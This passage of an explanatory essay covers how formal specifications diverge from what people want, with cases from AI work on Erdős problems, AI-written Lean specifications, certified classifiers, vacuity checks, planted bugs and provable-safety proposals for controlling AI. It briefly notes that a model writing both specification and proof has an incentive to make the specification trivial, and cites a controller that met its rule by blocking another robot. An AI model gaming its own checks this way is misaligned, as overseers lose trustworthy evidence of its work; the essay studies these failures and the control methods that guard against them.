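The best count of how often this happens comes from proofs in ordinary language. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running a Google DeepMind agent in December 2025 on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. Its built-in verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct. People could grade 200 of them:

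| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a problem Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 79% missed the point. Usually the agent had chosen a legitimate but wrong meaning for a technical term, because nobody had told it the conventions of Bloom's website. A few problems had lost a condition on the website or in Erdős's own papers. For problem 75, the agent solved a non-trivial question that the website had copied accurately from Erdős, and only outside experts realised that Erdős had stated it wrongly. A proof checker would not have helped with any of these, since the mathematics was right. (Even the 13 are not all discoveries, because 8 of them already had solutions in the literature. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns for this reason against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate.)

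An AI that tries every problem will succeed most often where a slip has made the problem easy, so it does not follow that 79% of Erdős problems are ambiguous or badly stated. Suppose that 70 of 700 problems have an easy misreading, and the AI solves 70% of those but only 2% of the other 630. It then has 49 solutions to unintended problems and about 13 to intended ones. The unintended solutions make up about 79% of its successes, although only a tenth of the problems have an easy misreading. If a stronger AI produced the same 49 unintended solutions but solved 30% of the other 630 problems, it would have 189 intended solutions, and the unintended share would fall to 21%.

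The same selection could operate on software, where an automated search will succeed soonest on the weakest specifications.

Later results on Erdős problems needed similar sorting. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reviews an earlier project in which an AI searched for Lean proofs of 353 formal statements and settled nine. These nine belonged to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Another of the seven, problem 741, used the word "density" without saying which kind. The AI disproved the claim for one kind and proved it for a second, but it remains open for a third.

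For their own benchmark of 68 open problems, Adamczewski and Bloom fixed one statement for each problem in advance. Where a problem had several readings, Bloom picked the one closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest. He also reviewed every statement that an AI had translated. An answer counts only if it proves or disproves exactly that statement, with every definition unchanged. This approach works because one expert knows the problems well and there are only 68.

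### Specifications that AI writes for code

In those cases, people had usually written the formal statement. When AI writes software with a proof, it may write the specification too. Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often such a specification gets past the checker but misses what the user asked for, and the most direct attempt to measure this shows why a good figure is hard to get.

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, which pair descriptions of small programming tasks with reference specifications in Lean. The researchers gave the 350 tasks to one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in four set-ups. These were a plain prompt and three more elaborate pipelines from earlier research, including the ones that came with the two benchmarks. The first test was whether the model's specification type-checked in Lean, and so was well-formed.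 For VERINA, the researchers also tried the specifications on examples of right and wrong outputs.

| Set-up | VERINA: type-checked (of 189) | VERINA: passed all examples (of 189) | CLEVER: type-checked (of 161) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 161 | 29 | 138 |
| VERINA's pipeline | 173 | 0 | 111 |
| CLEVER's pipeline | 173 | 95 | 145 |
| LeanAide | 181 | 61 | 135 |

Across the four set-ups, 688 of 756 attempts at VERINA tasks type-checked, but only 185 passed the examples. The evaluation scored 469 attempts as not passing, but 357 of these had run into errors in the testing software, including all 165 non-passing attempts from VERINA's own pipeline. There was too little evidence to call any of the other 112 a real mistake. The remaining 102 attempts had no usable score. The results therefore don't establish that the 503 attempts that type-checked but did not pass were wrong.

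One task was to remove duplicates from a list and sort it. The model's specification correctly required ascending order, no duplicates and the same members as the input, but the specification scored zero on all 20 examples because Lean could not automatically check whether the conditions held. The experiment does not show whether the rate of missed requirements is low or high.

The experiment also cannot show whether a model will write a trivial specification to make its proof succeed, because the model only had to write specifications and had no proof to make easier. That incentive would arise when the same system writes both. Individual bad specifications are well documented, such as one by GPT-4 that an empty list satisfied.

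To test their scoring methods, Nair and colleagues wrote some faulty specifications themselves. The task was to take a whole number x and return any larger whole number y. A specification for it has two parts, a precondition, which sets out the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which sets out what the output must satisfy. They tried each specification on six right outputs, six wrong ones and three inputs that it ought to cover:

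| Inputs covered | Condition on output | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| All | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| None | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The last specification is vacuous. It does not require the right output for any input, so every program satisfies it, including one that always returns 0. Anyone who tested only the specification's condition on outputs would find no errors. The researchers do not know how often models make this mistake.

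The reference specifications, which serve as the answer key, can also be wrong. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle with base a and height h effectively misplaces a bracket, so it restricts the answer only when a = 0. A program that returns 999 for a = 2 and h = 3 would therefore satisfy it. The model's own specification correctly required ah/2, at least for nonnegative lengths.

The reference specification for adding x and y looks even worse. As printed in the paper, it requires that there is some number r such that, *if* the program returns r, then r − x − y = 0. If x = 2 and y = 3, a program that returns 999 satisfies this, because r can be 5, and 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 whatever the program does. The "if" should have been an "and". Nair and colleagues discuss this example and read it as an ordinary requirement to return x + y, which suggests how easily even specialists miss a vacuous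 three-line specification. Some tools help people catch such errors, but a benchmark can't detect an error that its own reference specification shares.

### Certified image classifiers

An older line of AI research used a specification that was precise and checkable but sometimes wrong. Image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, can change their answer after changes to its pixels that are too small for a person to see. Researchers responded with classifiers that come with a mathematical certificate for a given picture. The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same as long as no pixel's brightness, measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes by more than some limit ε.

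People want the right label. The certificate guarantees that only if the original label was right and no change within the limit alters what the picture shows. The second condition is a domain assumption, and it fails when ε is large. At ε = 0.5, any picture can become a uniform grey, since black pixels can rise to 0.5 and white ones can fall to it. If a classifier labelled one picture 3 and another 8, and had certificates for both at that limit, it would have to label the same grey square both 3 and 8, which is impossible. All the pictures with certificates at that limit must therefore have the same label.

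In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits so that people saw a different digit, even though the changes stayed within a certified limit below 0.5. The classifier kept its old label, as its certificate required, and was therefore wrong. A classifier without the certificate could have changed its label.

A smaller ε avoids the false assumption but gives less protection, and no single value is right for every change. Raising a black background to a dark grey of 0.3 leaves a white digit legible, but changing a few faint pixels by the same amount may close the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The certificate measures distance in brightness, which can be defined mathematically, because nobody has a formula for what a person sees.

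## Ways to check a specification against what people want

Nobody has a formula for what people want from an exchange or an aircraft, so no tool can compare a specification directly with those wants. But developers can look for signs that the two differ. Several methods give them something easier to judge than a page of logic, such as a bug the specification fails to exclude or a wrong answer it accepts.

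### Planting bugs

If a specification captures what its author wants, a program that does something else should fail it. Engineers can test this by deliberately adding a bug to a verified program and rerunning the proof. If the proof still succeeds, either the specification doesn't exclude that bug or something is wrong with the proof.

Engineers at CertiK checked a specification by breaking the program it described, which creates a new digital coin. The program must also give the coin's owner permission to mint more, and the specification required the owner to hold that permission whenever the program finished successfully. The Move Prover, a verification tool for the blockchain language Move, accepted the original program. The engineers then changed the line that stores the permission so that it destroyed the permission instead, and the prover accepted that version too. It even accepted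 the postcondition "false", which no successful run can satisfy.

The problem came from the specification of a library function that the program relied on, which returns the address a coin belongs to. The prover couldn't yet express the real address, so as a stopgap the specification stated that the function always returns address 0. Only the coin program's owner can run it, and the library then checks that the owner's address, 1234 in CertiK's example, matches the coin's address. Since 1234 is not 0, the prover derived that the program always stops with an error. The program's own specification covered only successful runs, and under the stopgap there were none, so any postcondition held. CertiK worked around this by specifying that the function could return any address, which is a sound overapproximation.

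An engineer who plants bugs by hand will mostly try the ones that come to mind. Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, automated the search. Many altered programs pass a proof legitimately, because specifications deliberately leave some choices open. For example, a sorting specification shouldn't dictate the sorting method. Ji's tool therefore also runs the program's ordinary tests, which are usually written by different people with the same aims.

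One of Ji's examples is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. Its specification requires each number in the result to be one more than the number in the same position in the input. The tool alters the function so that it also drops the last number, and the proof still succeeds, because the specification doesn't mention the list's length. But an ordinary test expects [0, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 3], and the altered function returns [1, 2]. There are five possible outcomes:

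| Proof | Tests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fail | The specification lacks something people wanted |
| Succeeds | Pass, and they cover the altered code | The specification leaves this open on purpose |
| Succeeds | Pass, but they don't cover the altered code | Unclear, so a person has to decide |
| Fails | Pass | The tests lack something |
| Fails | Fail | Both work as they should |

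Ji first tried the tool on Diem, a payment system from Meta, altering the code in 404 places. Sixteen altered versions passed the proof, and 13 of them revealed real omissions. The tests flagged eight of the 13, and Ji confirmed the other five by hand. The most serious omission involved a counter that the program increases by 1 after every transaction, so that nobody can submit the same transaction twice. The proof still succeeded when the tool changed the 1 to 0.

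The second trial was on s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It had 6,772 places to alter, and each proof took tens of minutes, so the tool kept the altered versions that came closest to passing the proof and altered them further. After 72 hours it had found 348 versions that passed. Ji examined 22 of these and found that 21 revealed real gaps in the specification. However, Ji had favoured versions that failed the tests, so the share among all 348 may be lower.

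*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes the specification slightly stricter, for example by changing ≤ to <, and reruns the original proof on the unchanged program. If the proof succeeds, the program does more than the original specification required, and a person has to judge whether the difference matters. The tool also has a check that takes much less computation, which tests whether the conditions on the output mention the input. The sorting specification that an empty list satisfies fails this check because it only compares elements of the output with each other.

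These and other techniques revealed ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Two were in an Amazon encryption library, whose specification would have accepted a program that encrypts every message as a single zero byte. The library's code appeared to be correct.

These methods work best when the program is better than its specification. That was true of IronFleet, where researchers found the gap by manually disabling the removal of duplicates. Planting bugs might also have drawn attention to Balancer's rounding, since both proved properties would have stayed true if the rounding direction were reversed. Somebody would still have had to see that the direction mattered. Planting bugs would not have exposed the main fault in MCAS. The detailed design required MCAS to act on one sensor, so a version that compared both sensors would have failed the check, and the specification would have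 seemed to catch a bug.

### Vacuity checks

The CertiK engineers had found a specification that held for a trivial reason. Tools can look for this directly. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the standard example of a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. A system in which no request can ever occur satisfies this rule, however it would have handled one.

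Under the original definition, a specification is vacuous for a given system if some part of it is irrelevant, meaning that people could replace that part with anything and the system would still satisfy the whole. Nobody can try every replacement, but if the part occurs only once, a single extreme replacement is enough. For the rule about requests, the extreme replacement is "false":

always (request ⇒ eventually answer)

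always (request ⇒ false)

The second line holds only if no request ever occurs. A model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, then tests both lines:

| System | Original rule | Rule with "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Requests occur, and all get answers | True | False |
| Requests occur, and some get no answer | False | False |
| No request can occur | True | True |

The last system passes vacuously. This result might lead an engineer to discover that the environment model never sends a request, perhaps because someone left out a connection.

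Specifications often pass vacuously in practice. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM reported that about 20% did so in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified blockchain program owned by Notional Finance, which found in January 2022 that the program allowed the same money to be spent twice. Part of the specification was vacuous, and people who inspected it had not noticed.

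Certora, the firm that verified parts of Balancer, builds a similar check into its prover. According to Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, the tool tries to prove each rule, then tries again with "false" in place of everything the rule is meant to establish. If the second proof also succeeds, the first is meaningless. The Move Prover has options that would have caught CertiK's problem in the same way. CertiK now uses them routinely, but warns that they don't detect every set of contradictory assumptions.

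Commercial model checkers include vacuity checks as standard. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that developers have no equivalent for the handwritten checks they use to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work.

A vacuity check could have caught the example program from Chapar that tested for a missing photo at a point where the test could never fail. It would also have caught the robot that blocked the maze. The robot's controller satisfied "if Blue reaches its goals, then Red reaches its goals" by stopping Blue, so it would also have satisfied "if Blue reaches its goals, then false".

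But the check tests a specification only against a particular program. It would flag the weak sorting specification for a program that always returns an empty list, but not for one that really sorts, even though the specification is just as weak. The check also doesn't find properties that nobody wrote down. Both of Balancer's proved properties had real content. In the 2005 model of WPA2, the check could have revealed that message 3 never arrives twice, but only after somebody had added a rule for handling a repeat. Certora's *Checking Specifications* likewise warns that its vacuity check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers, and recommends planting bugs to measure that. *Gambit* describes a tool Certora has published for planting them.

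### Testing the specification on examples

People who can't read a formal specification can often say whether a particular answer is right. Lahiri proposes using such answers to measure two properties of a specification. It is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. (Soundness has a different meaning for proof checkers, where it means that they accept no false theorems.)

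Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, shows how to measure both before anyone has written the program. The method starts with examples that pair an input with a correct output. A verifier first checks that the specification accepts each pair. The tool then changes the outputs to make them wrong, and the verifier checks each wrong pair in the same way. The completeness score is

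wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried

The best-known result concerns GPT-4's specification for finding the elements two lists have in common, which required every element of the result to be in both inputs but not the reverse. Take the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], which share 4 and 5:

| Output | Correct? | GPT-4's specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
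| [6] | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [5] | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The specification scored 0.6, meaning it rejected three of five wrong outputs. It accepted the other two, [4] and [5]. The repair changes one symbol, so that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both inputs. The expert reviewers who had rated the original "strong" had presumably misread its one-way condition as "if and only if".

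Lahiri's tool found at least two more specifications with the same undeserved rating. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for a list of small numbers. The tool also exposed mistakes in the examples. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25, and the verifier showed that a correct specification rejected the example.

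Lahiri's tool could handle only 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, partly because verifiers struggle with some kinds of logic even on small examples. The score also depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. Lahiri's tool created them through simple changes, such as dropping an element or adding a random one, but the most useful wrong outputs resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to generate plausible wrong outputs, then trains models to write specifications by rewarding them for the share of those outputs that a specification rejects.

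A single score can also hide the fact that a specification is too loose in one respect and too strict in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a function that switches letters between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The specification is too loose because it requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a function that turns every lower-case letter into Q would pass. It is also too strict because it excludes inputs such as "+", which the function should accept. A verifier accepted the specification despite both faults.

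A single example of an input and its correct output would have exposed the wrong formula in libcrux's specification. An example with Ana, Ben and Carla would show that a sorting specification allows people of the same age to change places. But such examples cannot reveal that a program takes longer when a secret bit is 1, because running time isn't part of the output. They would not have helped much with Infineon's keys either, because those keys all encrypted and decrypted correctly.

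### Asking the user

Somebody has to supply the correct answers. Most people won't write dozens of examples, so the questions have to be few and well chosen. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present a tool called TiCoder that asks about the inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Suppose a user wants a function that finds the elements two lists share:

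1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some programs return [2] and others return [2, 2].
3. TiCoder picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether [2, 2] is right.
4. The user answers no, and TiCoder discards the programs that return [2, 2].
5. After a few such questions, TiCoder shows the remaining programs, together with the tests the user approved.

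A test makes the best use of each answer when it divides the programs evenly. If five of ten programs pass and five fail, either answer removes five, but if nine pass and one fails, the answer may remove only one.

Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers. For each of three short tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from a set written by AI, or decide that none was correct. They were right 40% of the time with a plain list of five programs, and 84% of the time when they first answered yes or no to two of TiCoder's tests. With the tests, they also reported less mental effort and took no longer.

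This is a large effect, but each percentage is based on only 15 judgements. The researchers chose tests that were sure to remove at least one wrong program, and they told participants what each function should do, so nobody had to work out their own intent. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from universities.

A second version of TiCoder asked participants to type the correct output themselves. They then picked the right program 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One question asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, agreed with it, but half of those who had to type an answer typed 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. The researchers also note that people shown a wrong answer might not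 always notice.

Disagreements between specifications can also prompt questions. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compares formal versions of the same request in different languages. It concludes that a disagreement can reveal plausible readings but not which one the user meant, so the user has to confirm the intended reading.

If the tool had produced both versions of Erdős problem 124, a question of this kind could have distinguished them before an AI solved the easier one. Bloom could have said which version mathematicians cared about, though nobody could ask Erdős, who died in 1996. Asking also helps only if the answer is right, and the Boeing engineer who asked about faulty readings got a wrong answer. And if every candidate program has the same omission, their outputs won't differ because of it, so TiCoder won't generate a question about it.

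### Looking for properties nobody has thought of

All these methods start from an existing specification, program or set of examples. Hazard analysis starts from the harm that people want to avoid. Nancy Leveson, who traced most software-related accidents to unsafe requirements, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which has four steps:

1. List the losses that nobody will accept, such as deaths, and the hazardous situations that could lead to them.
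2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including people, with the commands they give and the information they get back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, including cases where every part works but a controller has a false picture of the situation.

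The answers become constraints that engineers can add to the specification. For the A320's ground spoilers, the third step might produce this table:

| Command to open the spoilers | Possible danger |
|---|---|
| Given | The spoilers open in flight |
| Withheld | They stay shut on the runway |
| Given too late | They open after the aircraft has used up much of the runway |
| Continued too long | They stay open when the pilots abandon the landing and climb |

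The A320's designers had clearly considered the first danger. The second and third raise the question of how the computer could classify an aircraft on the runway as still flying. One answer is that its wheels are carrying too little weight. For Wi-Fi, an analyst taking the same step would ask what happens if a device installs a key at the wrong moment, which is close to the question that led a researcher to KRACK.

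Such reconstructions are easy in hindsight and don't prove that a team would have found these hazards at the time. STPA makes it harder to overlook a category of danger, but analysts still have to recognise the circumstances that make a command unsafe and include the right things in the diagram. Few people analysing a program before 2018 would have drawn the processor's cache as a way for information to leave the program, so STPA would probably have missed Spectre.

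Problems that analysts miss may still show up in use. Lahiri notes that software can check its specification every time it runs, which covers real conditions that no tester tried, but slows the program down and reveals a violation only when one occurs. These checks don't reveal what the specification lacks, so people also have to monitor the assumptions behind it and the outcomes they care about. For example, an exchange can monitor the value of its depositors' shares even if nobody has worked out how a trader might reduce it.

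Monitoring helps most when a warning comes before the serious harm and somebody can act on it. Such a warning came on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, but the captain's entry in the maintenance log was incomplete. Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, so there was no earlier flight to learn from. Balancer's losses were visible at once, but its engineers could no longer pause the pools. An attacker could have used the flaws in Wi-Fi and Infineon's keys to read private data without users noticing.

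### Whose answer counts

Each of these methods eventually needs a person to decide whether a planted bug matters, whether an output is wrong or which losses are unacceptable. This is why Lahiri writes that a specification has no oracle other than the user.

TiCoder has one user, and the researchers fixed the correct answers in advance. Most of the systems that failed served several groups. The 737 MAX had to suit the airlines that bought it, the pilots who flew it and the passengers. These groups would agree on some questions, since none of them wanted the aircraft to dive. But an airline that pays for extra pilot training may disagree with a passenger about how much pilots should have. Boeing's engineers could therefore have checked their specification carefully with one group and still got it wrong for another.

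Asking more questions can resolve a misunderstanding between groups of users, but not a conflict of interest. When an exchange that deals in whole units sells something worth 9.9, it has to charge either 9 or 10. The trader would prefer 9, and the depositors would prefer 10.

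## How provable safety for AI is meant to work

Some researchers want mathematical proof to be the main way to control very capable AI, even though people would still have to judge the specification. They think every alternative gives weaker assurance. They also want to prove more than most people who verified earlier systems tried to, including facts about an AI's effects on the world.

### Why Tegmark and Omohundro want proof

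In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro take the strongest position. They argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost any mental task.

Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary that can hack as well as the best human experts, since an AGI could do so on its own or for a malicious person. Developers currently train models on human feedback, which makes harmful behaviour rarer, and then test them. These tests can reveal problems but can't show that there are none. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite a theoretical result that if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompts can still bring it back.

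Tegmark and Omohundro base their central argument on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. They infer that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. For example, someone could in principle check every state of a machine with a million reachable states. If all of them are safe, the list of checks is a proof. So if no proof exists, some state must be unsafe, and a capable adversary may find a route to it. A machine could also be safe without anyone having found the proof, but people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence that an adversary can manipulate.

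People can also use a proof without trusting whoever found it. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof into two halves of length n reduces the search from about 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, or from about a trillion to two million when n = 20. Checking a proof is far easier. The checker for one system, Metamath, is about 300 lines of code, and its running time grows only in proportion to the proof's length. An untrusted AI could therefore write both a program and its proof, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

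Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this. Programs would carry proofs, and chips would not run a program without one. If a terrorist tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the AI would not produce the design without a proof that it was safe, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones meant to spread it would not fly.

People would still write the specifications, with help from AI. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, as the 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem show.

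*Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* argues that work on provable safety can start before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans". Many useful properties are much simpler, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Another example is a chip that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, so that whoever issues the tokens can shut down an AI running on the chip by withholding them.

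### World model, safety specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro later joined 15 other researchers in setting out a common framework for such proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The framework has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI satisfies the specification.

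A world model lets a proof cover outcomes such as injuries or blackouts, rather than only what a program outputs for a given input. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model states the domain assumptions, D, and the safety specification is the requirement, R, so the proof covers both lines of their scheme. D can still be false, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that any method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

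The AI's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose actions, and m is the world model. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the pair (π, m), such as the probability that somebody gets hurt. The system passes if the verifier shows that this number lies in an acceptable range. For each state and action, m can give a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, because exact probabilities aren't always known.

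Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for world models has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can see inside |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
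| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the safety specification covers every possible world |

One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors, for example, and a looser one of the people around it.

The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 3 are increasingly systematic tests, and levels 4 and 5 are automated searches for inputs that make the AI misbehave. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. At level 8, the verifier also measures how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives an upper limit on the true probability of failure, provided the world model is right, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees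 need at least level 8.

### Where the safety specification comes from

The scale for safety specifications has eight levels:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can see inside |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts |
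| 5 | A combination of parts that AI wrote and people audited |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

Engineers already work at level 3 when they specify that a robot must not collide with anything or that a drone must stay within a safe region. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can help. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car to keep a safe distance, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

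A general-purpose assistant would need a broader rule, perhaps one that forbids harm. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm by giving every outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and every situation a default utility that people can normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and another action would have led to a better one. Suppose a household's default is 0.8, for an evening with reliable electricity. A controller causes harm if it cuts the power, reducing the household's utility to 0.3, when it could have left the power on. If it supplies the power but withholds a discount that would have raised the utility to 0.9, it does not cause harm, because 0.8 is not below the default. The researchers call this definition only a starting point and acknowledge that it would be difficult to build into a complex world model.

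*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a British research programme, suggests a similar condition. The AI's controller must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Another approach is to learn the specification from data about what people choose. But many different sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data, and people usually can't inspect what the AI has learned. A related method treats the human and the AI as partners in a game. Both are scored on how well the human's preferences are satisfied, but only the human knows those preferences, so the AI has a reason to ask and to accept correction.

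When nobody can state exactly what is safe, a stricter condition may be enough. For example, a specification could require an AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world, which would also rule out many harmless actions. Designers can also apply several specifications at once. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree, much as TiCoder does with programs.

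They acknowledge that a simple stand-in for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises it. This is one reason they require a safety specification that an AI can satisfy completely. An AI maximising an unlimited score always has a reason to push further, but an AI required only to keep risk below a limit has no such reason once risk is below it.

### A power-grid controller

Dalrymple lists running an electricity grid among the possible applications. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an AI decides every five minutes how many generators to run. Each can supply 400 megawatts (MW), and running fewer saves money. A blackout occurs if demand exceeds what the working generators can supply.

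- **Safety specification:** the probability of a blackout in the next five minutes is at most 1 in a million.
- **World model:** demand changes by at most 50 MW in five minutes. Each generator fails in that time with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. To keep the proof simple, the model records current demand only in bands of 100 MW.

Demand is now 1,130 MW, which the model records as "between 1,100 and 1,200". The model then widens this range by 50 MW at each end, so it allows for demand anywhere from 1,050 to 1,250 MW in the next five minutes.

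The AI proposes four generators with a total capacity of 1,600 MW. If one fails, the other three can supply 1,200 MW, which is too little if demand reaches 1,250 MW. The chance that at least one of four fails can be about 4 in 10,000, or 400 times the limit, so the verifier rejects the proposal.

The AI then proposes five generators. If one fails, the rest can supply 1,600 MW, which is plenty. A blackout now requires at least two failures. Five generators make ten pairs, and each pair fails with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, so the probability of a blackout is at most

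10 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷

This is a tenth of the limit, so the verifier approves the action and the controller carries it out.

The proof is about generators and demand, so it would be just as valid if a hostile AI had made the proposal. That is why Dalrymple and colleagues say their approach does not depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone can interpret it.

Somebody still has to choose the limit. A limit of one in a million for each five-minute period allows roughly a 10% chance of a blackout each year, because a year contains 105,120 such periods. With five generators and the same demand all year, the proved bound on that yearly chance is about 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues want limits like these to come from public deliberation, since the people who bear the risk should have a say.

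A verifier can also check a whole controller before deployment. The proof then has to cover every starting condition in some large set, not just the current one. If the proof fails, the verifier may find a situation in which the controller breaks the rule, which the developers can use in further training.

### Sound overapproximation

Four generators would have been enough. Demand was 1,130 MW and could rise only to 1,180 MW, which three generators can supply. The verifier rejected the proposal because the model's wide bands allowed a rise to 1,250 MW.

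This model is a sound overapproximation, like the one in seL4's timing proof. The value of such a model comes from a simple chain, in which "⊆" means "all of these are among":

real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours ⊆ acceptable behaviours

A model is sound if it includes everything the real system can do. The verifier proves that everything the model allows is acceptable, so if the model is sound, everything the real system can do is acceptable too. When the model is too broad, the verifier may reject a safe action, as it did here, which meant running an extra generator. It won't approve an unsafe action as long as the model is sound.

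A model that is too narrow has the opposite effect. If the model had assumed that demand always stays within its current band, the verifier would have approved four generators, because the remaining three could supply 1,200 MW if one failed. But demand of 1,190 MW could have risen to 1,240 MW, and a single generator failure could then have caused a blackout despite a valid proof.

Overapproximation can also deal with people, whom nobody can model both accurately and understandably. The world model can list a range of actions for each person, without guessing how likely each one is, and the proof must hold whichever they choose. For example, a model of a power grid might allow for any household plugging in or unplugging an electric car at any moment.

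Dalrymple and colleagues would also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves that a property holds for n steps in the model, then it holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 100,000 and the AI takes a step every five minutes, the probability of staying safe throughout is 99.7% for a day but only 35% for a year. One way to keep this probability high is to approve an AI for a short period and require a new proof before it continues.

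### The backup controller

The proposals include a backup controller, a simpler program that only has to bring the system to a safe state. Rejecting an action isn't enough to make a grid safe, because someone or something still has to run the grid. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway would be dangerous for the same reason.

Dalrymple describes a design in which the verifier checks each action before the AI takes it. The verifier must certify that the backup would still very probably be able to recover after the action. If the verifier can't certify this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately.

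Suppose the grid's backup works by starting standby generators, which takes 15 minutes, and drawing 400 MW from a battery in the meantime. The backup then needs 400 × ¼ = 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the battery, which now holds 130. The AI proposes to sell 20 MWh. That would leave 110, so the verifier approves. The AI then proposes to sell another 20, which would leave 90, less than the backup needs. The verifier rejects the sale, and the backup takes over while the battery still holds 110 MWh.

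The backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible. If the system starts in a state from which the backup can recover, and every approved action leads to another such state, then by induction the backup can recover at every step, with at least the probability the verifier certified for that step.

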